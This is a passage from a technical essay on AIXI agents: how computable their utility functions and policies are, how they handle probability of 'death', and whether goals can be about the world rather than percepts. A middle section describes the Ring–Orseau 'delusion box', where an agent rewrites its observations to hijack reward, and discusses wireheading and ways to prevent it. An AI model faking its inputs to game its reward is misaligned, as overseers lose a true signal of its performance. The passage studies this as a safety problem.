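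Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the earlier example in which action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction first, shows the effect in numbers. Always choosing 1 is worth 1, as before. An agent that always chooses 2 receives its payment at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, and the discount weight is also 2⁻ᵗ, so its value is

$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23$$

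The agent therefore plays safe. If we subtract 3 from every reward, always choosing 1 is worth −2 and always choosing 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent takes the risk. The preference reverses whenever we subtract more than 1/2.

Adding a constant to each reward changes the goal, because it gives more to long histories than to short ones. If the constant were instead added to the utility of every history, finite or endless, the goal would stay the same, because the probabilities in P add up to one and every policy's value would rise by the same amount.

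Martin and colleagues suggest using this effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks. The proposal also works only if the agent values an ending at 0, which depends on how we score finite histories, not on intelligence or planning.

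### Does missing probability measure the risk of death?

The death interpretation is very general, since a semimeasure can represent any sequence of death probabilities. But the missing probability in the universal mixture may not be a good estimate of the agent's risk. Suppose the true environment carries a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. The mixture also contains a safe version of it, with the same percepts rescaled so that the risk is 0. Each time the agent survives, the odds of the risky version against the safe one are multiplied by 0.9, so after 44 steps they have fallen to about a hundredth of their initial value.

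Martin and colleagues prove that, in any computable environment of this kind, an agent that keeps surviving comes to expect almost no risk from the actions it is taking. The same would happen to any Bayesian who considered both a risky and a safe version of the environment, because only death favours the risky version and the agent never observes its own death. AIXI may still believe that other actions are deadly. An agent that stays safely on top of a cliff receives the same percepts whether or not jumping would kill it, so it has no reason to change its mind about jumping.

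A decision often depends on the agent's estimate for an action it does not take, and that estimate depends heavily on the prior. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about his paper with Hutter, Wyeth repeats doubts about the death reading. The survival results lend some support to those doubts because they show how little the agent can learn from experience about its own risk of death.

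### Treating the loss as ignorance

If the missing probability represents ignorance, every history continues forever, so the goal only has to score infinite histories. The agent's beliefs then fit many probability distributions, which differ in how they assign the missing probability to continuations. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" for a closed, convex set of distributions that represents a belief. Here the credal set of a semimeasure ν contains every distribution p that satisfies p(A) ≥ ν(A) for each event A.

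A set of distributions gives a range of expected utilities, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing within the range. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value to probabilities that do not add up. For the semimeasures and bounded utilities considered here, it equals the worst expected utility that any distribution in the credal set allows:

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p\,\in\,\text{credal set of }\nu}\ \int u\,dp$$

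The agent chooses the policy that makes this minimum as large as possible. Decision theorists call this the max-min rule.

We can also calculate the integral step by step. Let g(h) be the lowest utility of any endless history that begins with h. This is the utility the agent has secured by the time it reaches h. It never falls as the history gets longer, because new percepts can only rule out continuations. For a continuous utility function,

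$$\oint u\,d\nu=g(\text{start})+\sum_{h}\nu(h)\,\big[g(h)-g(h^-)\big]$$

where h⁻ is the history one step before h, and ν(h) is the probability that the interaction gets as far as h. Each increase in secured utility counts in proportion to the probability of reaching it.

In the perilous environment, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so before the first step the agent has already secured a reward of at least 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. Receiving a 2 at step t raises the secured utility by 2⁻ᵗ. If the agent always chooses 2, this happens with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so the expected increases add up to 1/3 and the total is 4/3, the same value as before.

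| Reading of the missing probability | Possible rewards | Always choose 1 | Always choose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death, after subtracting 3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case, after subtracting 3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 |

The third row shows an awkward feature of the worst-case rule. The environment never gives a reward of 0, but if 0 is listed as a possible reward, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, as under recursive values, and the agent becomes cautious again. If the lowest possible reward is c, always choosing 2 has value 2/3 + 2c/3, so the preference reverses at c = 1/2. A designer could change the agent's behaviour by adding a reward to the list that no plausible environment would give.

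One advantage of the worst-case rule over the death reading of discounted reward is that subtracting 3 from every reward, as in the last row, leaves the preference unchanged. The worst-case rule treats every history as endless, so each history loses the same discounted total and both values fall by exactly 3.

One argument for assuming the worst comes from *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, which notes that natural axioms on preferences imply the max-min rule when beliefs are convex sets of distributions. Wyeth and Hutter, however, say that treating the loss as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the paper as one line of evidence that pessimism in the face of ignorance may be natural, but says the implications for rationality need further study. His evidence includes a theorem about computability.

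### Approaching the value from below

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach it from below, if the agent's beliefs are lower semicomputable and its utility function on endless histories is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. This holds for the best policy and for any fixed policy that is lower semicomputable. The theorem covers discounted reward with no negative rewards and many other goals.

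The step-by-step formula shows why the theorem is plausible.

1. A program can approach the secured utility g(h) from below. This uses Kőnig's lemma, a result about infinite trees that rests on the same reasoning as the earlier argument about unsettled segments.
2. As the program runs longer, it finds more environments that print a given percept, so its estimates of the probabilities ν(h) rise.
3. Secured utility never falls along a history, so none of the terms in the sum is negative. Raising a probability can then only raise the total. Raising the utilities cannot lower the worst case either.
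4. To approach the best value, the program works on more and more policies side by side and keeps the highest estimate found so far.

On the death reading, the third step fails if rewards are negative. Suppose every reward is −1. As the computation runs, each further percept that a program prints adds a chance of losing a point, so the estimate of the value falls. The value is then upper semicomputable (a program can approach it from above) but typically not lower semicomputable. If rewards can have either sign, the estimate may both rise and fall.

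On the death reading, a history that stops is worth the rewards received so far. When further losses are possible, this is more than the utility the agent has secured, because a longer history could have lost more. The value is then no longer the Choquet integral of discounted reward. Adding a constant to each reward can therefore change both what the agent does and whether a program can approximate the agent's value from below.

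The theorem gives only limited support to pessimism, because a similar result holds for an agent that assumes the best continuation instead of the worst. The best utility still possible never rises as the history gets longer. The same argument in reverse then shows that a program can approach the optimistic value of a computable goal from above, but neither assumption makes the value computable.

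### From values to policies

Losing lower semicomputability does not move the agent's policy up the hierarchy. Wyeth and Hutter note that limit computable values already give limit computable ε-optimal policies, so lower semicomputable values do not directly improve on this. To choose between two actions, a program has to compare their values, and if it has only a rising estimate of each, the lower estimate may later overtake the higher one. Lower semicomputability can help elsewhere, for instance in proving that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, converges to AIXI.

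The upper bounds for reward also hold for every computable utility function, including those with negative values, as long as a program can score finite histories too and the utility satisfies the extended continuity condition. The argument that gave a single horizon for infinite histories then works for finite ones as well.

1. For any margin, such as 0.01, compute a horizon H beyond which nothing that happens, including an ending, can change the utility by more than 0.01.
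2. With a halting oracle, compute the probability of each history of up to H steps and the missing probability after each one. These are limit computable, so the oracle is enough.
3. Only finitely many policies differ within H steps. Compute the approximate value of each and take the highest.

A machine with a halting oracle can therefore compute the optimal value to any accuracy, so this value is limit computable. The general theorem that Leike and Hutter use for knowledge-seeking agents then implies that some ε-optimal policy is Δ⁰₂ and some optimal policy is Δ⁰₃. This argument does not depend on the sign of the rewards.

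Some goals make the agent much easier to compute. Suppose utility is the discounted number of times the agent presses a button, and the agent keeps its total so far if the interaction ends. Then the best policy under every belief is to press whenever it can act, unless pressing could end the interaction. If we interpret the missing probability as ignorance, every history is endless and this exception disappears. A one-line program that always presses is then optimal under the worst-case rule, even though the agent's beliefs are as uncomputable as AIXI's.

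### A goal that is provably harder

The argument for computable goals requires late endings to have little effect on utility. Iterative AIXI, the version that counts reward only in futures that never end, violates this condition. In Wyeth and Hutter's terms, the utility of an endless history is its discounted reward, and the utility of every finite history is 0. Even if an agent has collected nearly all the reward it could ever get, an ending a million steps later reduces its utility to 0. The effect of an ending doesn't shrink as the ending comes later, so the utility function is discontinuous at every endless history with positive reward.

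We have a lower bound here, unlike for knowledge-seeking. We saw earlier that for at least one universal computer, iterative AIXI has no limit computable ε-optimal policy once ε is small enough, while recursive AIXI has one for every universal computer. The two agents can have the same mixture and the same discounted reward on every endless history, differing only in the utility of histories that stop. For that universal computer, this difference alone means that sufficiently good policies cannot be computed even in the limit.

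Wyeth and Hutter say they intend to study a larger class of utility functions, including some at higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. No such paper appears to have come out by October 2026.

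## Can an agent pursue a goal whose score cannot be computed?

Suppose we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step n the agent answers "halts" or "runs forever" about program n, and a correct answer adds 2⁻ⁿ to its utility. Getting every answer right gives the highest possible utility, 1. Answers after step H change the total by at most 2⁻ᴴ, so this halting-answer goal is continuous and has a best policy. If the interaction never ends, utility depends only on the answers, so the best policy is the same in every environment, and any difficulty in finding it comes from the goal.

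No program can compute this utility, just as none can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's percepts. If the agent answers "halts" at every step forever, the utility of that history, written in binary, has a 1 in the n-th place if program n halts and a 0 if it doesn't, so computing it would solve the halting problem. The best policy also solves the halting problem, since its answer at step n correctly states whether program n halts.

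The best policy can be easy to find even when the score is uncomputable. In the earlier example where a press at step t counts only if program t halts, pressing at every step is best, because a press that doesn't count doesn't lower the score. With the halting-answer goal, however, every wrong answer lowers the score.

### A table of ten answers

There are 1,024 possible tables of ten answers, and in one of them all ten are correct. A program that reads its first ten answers from that table gets a utility of at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.999, whatever it answers afterwards. Some program therefore gets a utility within 0.001 of the best policy's.

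The same argument works for every continuous utility function and all beliefs. Let H be the horizon for a margin ε. A program can store a best policy's actions for all histories shorter than H in a table, then repeat one fixed action from then on. Later actions change utility by at most ε, so the program is ε-optimal from the start. With two possible percepts, the table needs 1,023 entries for ten steps and about 17.6 trillion for 44.

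A high-scoring program exists even for goals that nobody could state. For example, an agent could be rewarded for matching any infinite sequence of yeses and noes instead of the correct halting answers. Nearly all such sequences have no finite description, but for each of them, some table of ten answers scores at least 0.999.

The argument gives no method for finding the table. Suppose a program could take any margin and return a policy whose score on the halting-answer goal is within that margin of the best. For a margin smaller than 2⁻ⁿ, the policy would have to answer question n correctly, so the program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

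Keeping the margin constant doesn't help if one method must work for many goals. For each k, we can define a goal like the original, but with a list of questions that starts at program k. A wrong first answer lowers the score by 1/2. A method that turns each goal's description into a policy within 0.4 of the best would therefore decide whether program k halts, for every k, which no algorithm can do.

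Leike and Hutter deal with a similar problem when AIXI has a fixed lifetime. Only finitely many policies differ within that lifetime, so a finite table can hold the best one, which makes it computable. To avoid this trivial answer, they ask how hard it is to compute the policy when the lifetime is an input.

Instead of the full table, a designer could give the agent only the number of halting programs among the first ten, which fits in four bits. The agent runs all ten side by side until that many have halted, and then it knows that the rest run forever. Ten bits are enough for the first 1,000 programs, whereas a table of 1,000 coin flips usually needs about 1,000 bits. But no program can compute these counts for every length of list.

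### Staying close to the best later on

After step 10, the program with the table has to guess. At most 2⁻¹⁰ of utility remains, so its mistakes barely affect the total, but they are large compared with what it could still earn. Before step n, the agent can still earn 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, and half of that depends on the answer at step n. If a policy must never lose more than 40 per cent of what it could still earn, it has to get every answer right, which no program can do.

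Leike and Hutter use a relative standard of this kind. Their ε-optimal policies must be close to the best after every history, with values divided by the remaining discount weight. They prove that for some universal computers, every such policy for AIXI is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem. This result is therefore compatible with the existence of a table that is ε-optimal from the start. The relative standard is more suitable for an agent that has to keep acting, because under discounting a policy judged only from the start could do anything once little weight remained.

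The difference matters only when we allow a policy to fall short of the best by some margin. Wyeth and Hutter point out that, under their worst-case rule, a policy that is exactly best at the start remains best later, except after histories with probability 0.

### Simulating each program for a limited time

An agent without the table can run program n for, say, a million steps, then answer "halts" if the program has halted and "runs forever" if not. Its answer is wrong only for programs that halt after the limit. If the 12th program in the list is one of these, the agent's score drops by 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024.

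Raising the limit can correct the agent's mistakes but never adds new ones. For any k, there is a limit within which every program among the first k that ever halts will have halted, and with that limit the agent scores at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Its score therefore converges to 1 as the limit rises. But no program can compute a high enough limit from k, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

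Every runnable agent makes infinitely many mistakes. If one made only finitely many, we could add a table of corrections to it and get a program that solves the halting problem. The total loss can still be as small as we like, because the mistakes can come late.

In the original version, the agent has to answer before it has had enough time to simulate the program. It would do better if it could revise its answers. Suppose it returns to each program infinitely often, and question n adds 2⁻ⁿ if the agent's answers to it are right from some point on. The agent can then earn the full utility of 1 by making the same revisable guesses that make halting limit computable. The best policy is therefore computable, even though this utility function is discontinuous and no finite part of a history gives any information about the score.

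### How the levels combine

A machine with a halting oracle can compute the halting-answer utility to any accuracy, so this utility is limit computable, or Δ⁰₂. The conditional probabilities in the universal mixture are also Δ⁰₂. The argument used earlier to find the level of an agent with a computable goal extends to an agent that combines this utility with these probabilities, although neither Leike and Hutter nor Wyeth and Hutter state the result as a theorem.

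Suppose the utility function is Δ⁰ₙ and a program can compute the horizon H for every margin ε. Let m be the larger of 2 and n.

As before, we first replace the utility function with one that depends only on the first H steps. Yang and colleagues extend each history of H steps by repeating one fixed action and percept forever, then use the utility of the result, which is within ε of the utility of any other continuation. If an interaction ends before H steps, we use the utility of the finite history.

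The rest of the earlier argument then works with the oracle for Δ⁰ₘ in place of the halting oracle. Planning needs only finitely many sums, products and maximums, none of which raises the level. The best value is therefore Δ⁰ₘ, and so is some ε-optimal policy.

The assumption about the horizon is unnecessary if a machine with the same oracle can compute the utility of every endless history, because Yang and colleagues' search for the horizon then also works with the oracle.

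The claim about sums and products relies on Leike and Hutter's lemma that adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing Δ⁰ₘ functions gives another Δ⁰ₘ function. Read literally, the lemma is false, because they define a function's level by the exact comparison f(x) > q, where q is a fraction. Let f(k) always be √2. Let g(k) be −√2 if program k runs forever, and −√2 + 2⁻ᵗ if it halts after t steps. A program can decide whether either function exceeds a given q, because neither ever equals q and a long enough simulation of program k settles the comparison. But f(k) + g(k) is greater than 0 exactly when program k halts, so no program can decide whether the sum exceeds 0 for every k.

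The lemma does hold if we define a function's level by the oracle a machine needs to compute it to any desired accuracy. An ε-optimal policy requires only approximate values, so the derivation still works, and Leike and Hutter's upper bounds for these policies still hold.

This gives the following upper bounds for ε-optimal policies. In the middle row, for example, the utility and the mixture both require a halting oracle, and the same oracle works for both.

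| Goal | Level of utility | In a known, computable environment | With the universal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | Δ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂ |
| Say whether program n halts | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₂ |
| Say whether program n halts on every input | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₃ |

The goal in the last row therefore raises the level of a universal agent, while the halting-answer goal doesn't, because the agent's beliefs are already as hard to compute as that goal. If the mixture is rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one, it stays limit computable and the interaction never ends. A policy that always comes within 40 per cent of what remains must then answer every question correctly. No limit computable policy can do this, because whether a program halts on every input is not limit computable.

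For an agent with the same beliefs that maximizes discounted reward, limit computable ε-optimal policies exist. The goal in the last row is therefore provably harder than discounted reward for every choice of universal computer, whereas the earlier lower bound for iterative AIXI holds only for some choices.

### Finding a policy and checking the score

The claim that an agent can pursue a goal may mean that some policy scores well, that a method can find such a policy from the goal's description, or that the agent can work out how well it is doing. One of these can be true while another is false. The middle column of the table requires one program that takes any margin as input and returns a policy that stays within that margin after every history.

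| Goal | Is some program close to the best from the start? | Can one program find a policy for any margin? | Can the agent compute its score to any accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward, known computable environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discounted reward, universal mixture | Yes | No | Yes |
| Presses that count only if program t halts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Halting answers | Yes | No | No |

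Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction for learning. They prove that every continuous goal is PAC-learnable if the learner can consult an oracle that returns the exact utility of any endless history. For the halting-answer goal and a margin of 0.001, the learner could query the oracle on 1,024 histories, one for each table of ten answers, and keep the table with the highest utility. Without the oracle, their theorem covers only computable goals, and no algorithm can learn the halting-answer goal for every margin.

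The agent can partly check its own answers. If it answered "halts" and was right, it can confirm this by running the program until it stops. If it answered "runs forever", it may later see the program halt, and it can sometimes prove that it was right. But a sound proof system whose proofs a program can check can't prove this for every program that runs forever. If it could, searching for proofs while running the program would solve the halting problem. The agent therefore never learns whether some of its answers were right, and its upper and lower bounds on its score never meet.

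### Can a computable agent have an uncomputable preference?

In *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, the economists Richter and Wong assume that people can't use a preference they can't compute. They also consider a weaker limit, that people can't use one they can't define. The halting-answer goal meets the weaker condition, because it can be defined in a sentence, but not the stronger one. Richter and Wong show that many classical theorems of economics hold under either limit. A computable utility function still doesn't guarantee a method for every task. In *Computable Demand*, Richter and Wong (2000) show that algorithms exist for some of the tasks involved in working out what a consumer would choose, but not for others.

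In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (2024), the philosopher Josiah Lopez-Wild says he knows of no earlier systematic discussion of computability in philosophical work on decision theory. He considers agents that rank gambles, including gambles over infinitely many outcomes. He requires that, for any simple gamble, an algorithm can list everything the agent ranks strictly above that gamble and everything it ranks strictly below. He proves that if the ranking is also continuous and obeys the usual axioms of expected utility, the agent maximises the expectation of some computable utility function.

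These assumptions matter because computable versions of classical theorems can fail. *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) gives a counterexample to a well-known result on the existence of utility functions.

An agent with the halting-answer goal can't meet Lopez-Wild's condition. For each n, the agent strictly prefers one of two histories that differ only in the answer at step n. An algorithm that listed the agent's strict preferences would eventually list this preference and so reveal whether program n halts.

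Whether a runnable agent could still have the goal depends on what a utility function is. Lopez-Wild distinguishes two views. On the behaviourist view, a utility function is an observer's summary of the agent's preferences. The agent that simulates each program for a million steps then seems to have a different goal, the computable one of saying whether program n halts within a million steps, and its answers are perfect by that measure. On the mentalist view, utilities are psychologically real, so an agent might have the halting-answer goal and be unable to achieve it fully.

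An agent's answers alone can't show which of the two goals it has, but its other choices could. An agent that cares only about the first million steps has no use for more computing time, while one that wants the true answers would accept more time, raise its limit, and change a planned answer if someone proved that a slow program eventually halts. Behaviourists should accept this evidence too, since these choices also express preferences.

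In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues that an agent only needs expected utilities that it can update coherently, and doesn't have to compute the utility of a complete history. In his example, pressing a button once is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute the utility of every endless history, but an agent with a probability for each possible time of pressing can lower its expected utility after each day without a press. Similarly, an agent that gives program 7 a 30 per cent chance of halting can answer "runs forever" and expect 0.7 × 2⁻⁷ from that answer.

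Such expectations may be uncomputable even when the underlying probabilities are simple. Suppose a machine picks a program by flipping coins, runs it, and presses the button at step n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can easily simulate this process. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The expected utility is 20 times this probability minus 10, so it is uncomputable too.

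Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims so that the probabilities are hard to exploit with bets. He acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether programs halt. When delay has some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will do so. A reviewer commenting under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* questions whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, given how little is understood about agents with computable ones.

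Demski's proposal describes how a runnable agent could pursue the halting-answer goal, but building it would require changing more than AIXI's utility function. AIXI is uncertain about its percepts, but its definition uses the exact utility of each history, which leaves no room for uncertainty about whether program 7 halts. An agent that guesses whether the program halts needs beliefs about mathematics as well as about its environment.

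## Can the goal be about the world instead of the agent's observations?

Two programs can send the agent the same percepts whatever it does. Suppose one simulates a room with a camera pointing at a diamond, and the other sends a stored picture of a diamond. A utility function over histories must give both the same score because the histories are identical, but someone who wanted a diamond would care which program was producing the percepts.

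Both programs predict every percept correctly, so evidence never changes their relative weights. If the picture program is 10 bits shorter, the agent will always consider it 1,024 times as likely as the other program.

Yudkowsky writes in *Orthogonality Thesis* that AIXItl, the resource-limited version of AIXI, can only pursue goals that are "direct functions of its sensory data". He thinks it would not be easy to give it the goal of creating huge diamonds in its environment. De Blanc had a similar worry about the percept-based utility in his divergence theorem.

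The practical danger is that the agent fakes its percepts. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in which the agent can use a "delusion box" that rewrites its observations before they reach it. Suppose the box would give the agent a reward of 1 at every step, while working without the box yields 0.8 on average. If the agent believes with probability P that the box exists, its expected reward per step from using the box is at least P. Its expected reward from working without the box is at most 0.8P + (1 − P), which assumes that work yields the full 1 wherever there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds about 0.83, and exploring can raise P that high. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* relies on their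 work when it claims that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks" because it eventually hijacks its reward.

### Scoring programs instead of percepts

One early proposal, in the post *Universal agents and utility functions* by a writer called Anja, was to replace reward with a utility over whole histories. Since a history includes the agent's actions, the utility can penalise known ways of faking percepts. Alex Mennen's reply (2012) objects that the agent would exploit any gap in the penalties, and proposes a different change. A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens, so the utility function can take the program itself as an input:

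$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{q}2^{-|q|}\,U\big(q,\,a^{\pi,q}\big)$$

Here q ranges over programs, and a^{π,q} is the sequence of actions that policy π takes when q supplies the percepts. Once the agent has a history, the sum covers only the programs that reproduce it. The beliefs are the same as before, and the only change is that U is now inside the sum over programs, where it can give different scores to two programs with the same output. Mennen assumes U is bounded because the sum might not converge otherwise.

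For example, suppose the agent can press "grow" or "paint" once, and considers three programs.

| Program | Weight | After "grow" | After "paint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working machine | 1/2 | A diamond, and the screen shows one | No diamond, but the screen shows one |
| Fake machine | 1/4 | No diamond, but the screen shows one | No diamond, but the screen shows one |
| Broken machine | 1/4 | No diamond, and the screen is blank | No diamond, but the screen shows one |

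If utility is 1 when the screen shows a diamond, "paint" has expected utility 1 and "grow" has 3/4, so the agent chooses "paint". If utility is instead 1 when there is a diamond, "paint" has expected utility 0 and "grow" has 1/2, so the agent chooses "grow".

In the comments under Mennen's post, Anja points out that a utility over histories can reproduce these choices. It gives each history the average score of the programs that fit it, weighted by their probabilities (Mennen corrected the weighting):

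$$u(h)=\frac{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-|q|}\,U(q,a)}{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-|q|}}$$

In the example, the working machine and the fake one both show a diamond when the agent presses "grow", so pressing "grow" and seeing a diamond gets a value of (1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0) ÷ 3/4, or 2/3. The agent expects to see a diamond with probability 3/4, so "grow" is again worth 3/4 × 2/3, or 1/2.

So AIXI can act as if it cared about diamonds, even with a utility over histories. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because u is hardly a direct function of sense data when its definition contains the agent's entire prior. But it does affect what we can specify as the agent's goal, since the equivalent u has to change whenever the agent's beliefs do, while Mennen's U stays the same.

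The conversion also makes the utility harder to compute. If the lifetime is fixed and U is computable and non-negative, then u, like the conditional probabilities of M, is a ratio of two quantities that a program can approach only from below. It is therefore limit computable but generally not lower semicomputable.

With world-based goals, it also matters how we write the universal mixture ξ. For reward, ξ can be a sum over programs or a sum over environments, where an environment specifies only the probabilities of percepts. But in a sum over environments, the diamond program and the picture program are the same environment, so U cannot assign them different values.

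### What Rice's theorem rules out

An agent with a goal about diamonds in the world has to identify the programs that contain a diamond. Rice's theorem limits how an algorithm can do this. It applies to properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as "prints a 1 at some point". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

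The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a program that prints nothing lacks the property (if not, consider the opposite property), and let g be a program that has it. For any program p, we can write a new program that runs p without printing anything, then behaves like g if p halts. The new program has the property exactly when p halts, so an algorithm that decided the property would solve the halting problem. One instance of the theorem is the earlier point from Wyeth and Hutter that no algorithm can filter out the programs that stop printing.

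For AIXI's hypotheses, "what a program computes" means the percepts it prints in response to actions. The diamond program and the picture program print the same percepts, so no property of what they compute can distinguish them, decidable or not. A goal about diamonds must depend on how the program produces its percepts, for instance on its instructions or its memory. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to these properties, and some are easy to check. For example, a machine can run a program for a million steps and test whether the program's memory contains a certain pattern.

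But such checks depend on how the program encodes the world. Suppose our test looks for the pattern 10110. Another program can run the same simulation with every bit inverted, so the pattern becomes 01001, and invert the bits back before printing. The percepts are the same and the simulated diamond is arguably as real as before, but the test misses it. If the inversion takes 20 extra bits of code, this program has about a millionth of the original's weight, and there are infinitely many other encodings.

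We can't fix this by accepting every encoding. For any long enough record of a program's memory, some decoding rule turns it into a description of a diamond, so nearly every program would pass. The designer therefore has to either choose an encoding, which can let the property distinguish a diamond from a picture of one, or use a property that doesn't depend on the encoding and can't make that distinction.

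### Which world-goals can a program approximate?

Even after someone has chosen which memory pattern counts as a diamond, a program may be unable to compute the resulting utility, because it might have to run a simulation forever.

| Utility is … | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| the discounted number of steps with a diamond | Approach it from below |
| 1 if a diamond ever appears | Approach it from below |
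| 1 if there is a diamond at every step | Approach it from above |
| 1 if diamonds appear infinitely often | In general, not approach it even in the limit |

For the first two goals, the expected utility of a computable policy is also lower semicomputable, and so is the best achievable value. As in Wyeth and Hutter's theorem about utilities over histories, this is because no term is negative, so the estimates only rise as a program runs the hypotheses for longer.

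The value conditioned on a history is limit computable, as it is with reward. Some ε-optimal policies for the discounted count are therefore limit computable. An agent that cares about hidden diamonds need not be higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than one that maximizes reward.

A world-based goal can have a best policy even when it fails the continuity condition for histories. Mennen requires only that, for each program separately, U changes little between action sequences that first differ at a late enough step. Suppose the agent must predict at the first step whether a lamp it can't influence will flash infinitely often, and gets utility 1 if it is right. As a function of histories, this utility is discontinuous everywhere. But for a given program it depends only on the first action, so Mennen's condition holds and there is a best policy.

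The proof works because a finite number of programs carry nearly all the weight. When a sequence of policies converges, their utilities in each of these programs also converge, and the remaining programs have too little weight to matter. For some priors, the best policy can still be hard to find even with a halting oracle, because whether the lamp flashes infinitely often is a Π⁰₂ question.

### What counts as a diamond?

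A strong enough oracle would remove the difficulties in the last table by letting a machine determine whether a given pattern ever appears in a simulation, or appears infinitely often. But no oracle can determine which pattern ought to count as a diamond, because that question is about what the goal means.

Mennen claims in the post that the new formula removes the danger of wireheading, the tendency of an agent to manipulate its own reward or percepts. Anja replies that this is true only if the designer can specify which programs contain a delusion box. Mennen answers that AIXI considers both the honest program and the one that imitates it while doing something else in the background. I think Anja is right about what remains to be done. The agent does consider both programs, but someone has to write a U that recognises the imitation and scores it lower. For example, a designer who wants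 the agent to rescue a princess could write a rule that a video game also satisfies.

Hibbard proposes to learn the model first and attach the goal to it afterwards. His agent picks the single most probable program q₀ given its history, and then averages the utility over the possible internal states z of that program:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

The designer doesn't know in advance what the variables in q₀ will be, so the goal begins as a specification that an algorithm later matches to part of the model. The specification for a goal about a person's health, for example, might include the person's name, address and photographs. Hibbard shows that the utility is computable if the agent uses a finite kind of model, finds it by an approximate method, and has a matching algorithm that always halts.

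In one of his examples, the environment has three hidden variables, each true or false. The agent can observe two of them and gets utility 1 whenever its action matches the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite its observations. The third variable always equals the previous value of one of the observed variables, so an agent that keeps observing can match it every time. If the agent overwrites its observations, it has to predict the variables from its model, which has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step. The errors build up until its guesses are no better than chance, so the agent leaves its observations alone.

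Hibbard acknowledges that this is an example, not a general proof. If the environment were deterministic, an agent that had learned it perfectly would have no reason to keep observing. The method also has trouble with the two programs at the start of this section, because an agent that keeps only the most probable model would pick whichever program was shorter. If the picture program were shorter by one bit, Mennen's agent would put the chance of a real diamond at 1/3, and Hibbard's would treat it as 0.

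The matching step needs some prior knowledge of the environment. Hibbard considers it impossible to define a model-based utility without any. He argues that reward doesn't avoid the problem, because knowing that a signal accurately indicates what the agent should do is already substantial knowledge. A universal agent's beliefs rule out almost nothing, but its designers may know a lot about the world it will act in and can build that knowledge into the specification. In a program where the specification matches nothing, U can be set to 0. The goal is then well defined everywhere, but it captures what the designers meant only in worlds that resemble the one they had in mind.

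In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed value-learners, agents that are uncertain about their utility function. Such an agent weights several candidate utility functions by their probability given the history. Its designers don't need to write the final goal in advance, but they must supply the rule that connects evidence to candidates. If that rule treats a picture of a diamond as proof of a diamond, the agent will learn the wrong goal.

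### When the true world is not among the programs

Mennen's formula also assumes that one of the programs is an exact simulation of the world. This may be false if the world is at least as complex as the agent. AIXI is uncomputable, so a world that contained AIXI would be uncomputable too, and no program in the mixture could simulate it exactly. Giving the agent an oracle and a larger class of hypotheses doesn't help if the agent is part of the world, because the world then contains the oracle too.

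AIXI can still predict its percepts about as well as any program can, which is enough when the goal is reward, because reward is a percept. For a goal about the world, the agent would evaluate U only on approximations, which it selects by how well they predict percepts. Two approximations could predict the camera's images equally well even if a sealed vault is full of diamonds in one and empty in the other, and nothing in the learning process favours the one that is right about the vault.

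One could restrict U to goals on which all good predictors of percepts nearly agree, but this would exclude goals about things that never affect the agent's percepts. Those are the goals that most clearly need a world-based utility.

### Giving values to events

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski objects to "reductive utility", the view that an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe and that its utility must be a computable function of these configurations. On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must contain a way to detect beauty in configurations of quarks.

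Computability also excludes some simple goals, such as the one in Demski's button example. His alternative, which he takes from the Jeffrey–Bolker version of decision theory, assigns values directly to events. An event is anything the agent can have a belief about, such as "there is a diamond in the vault", and the theory doesn't require complete worlds to exist at all. Values only have to fit together. If events A and B can't both happen, then

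$$U(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,U(A)+P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

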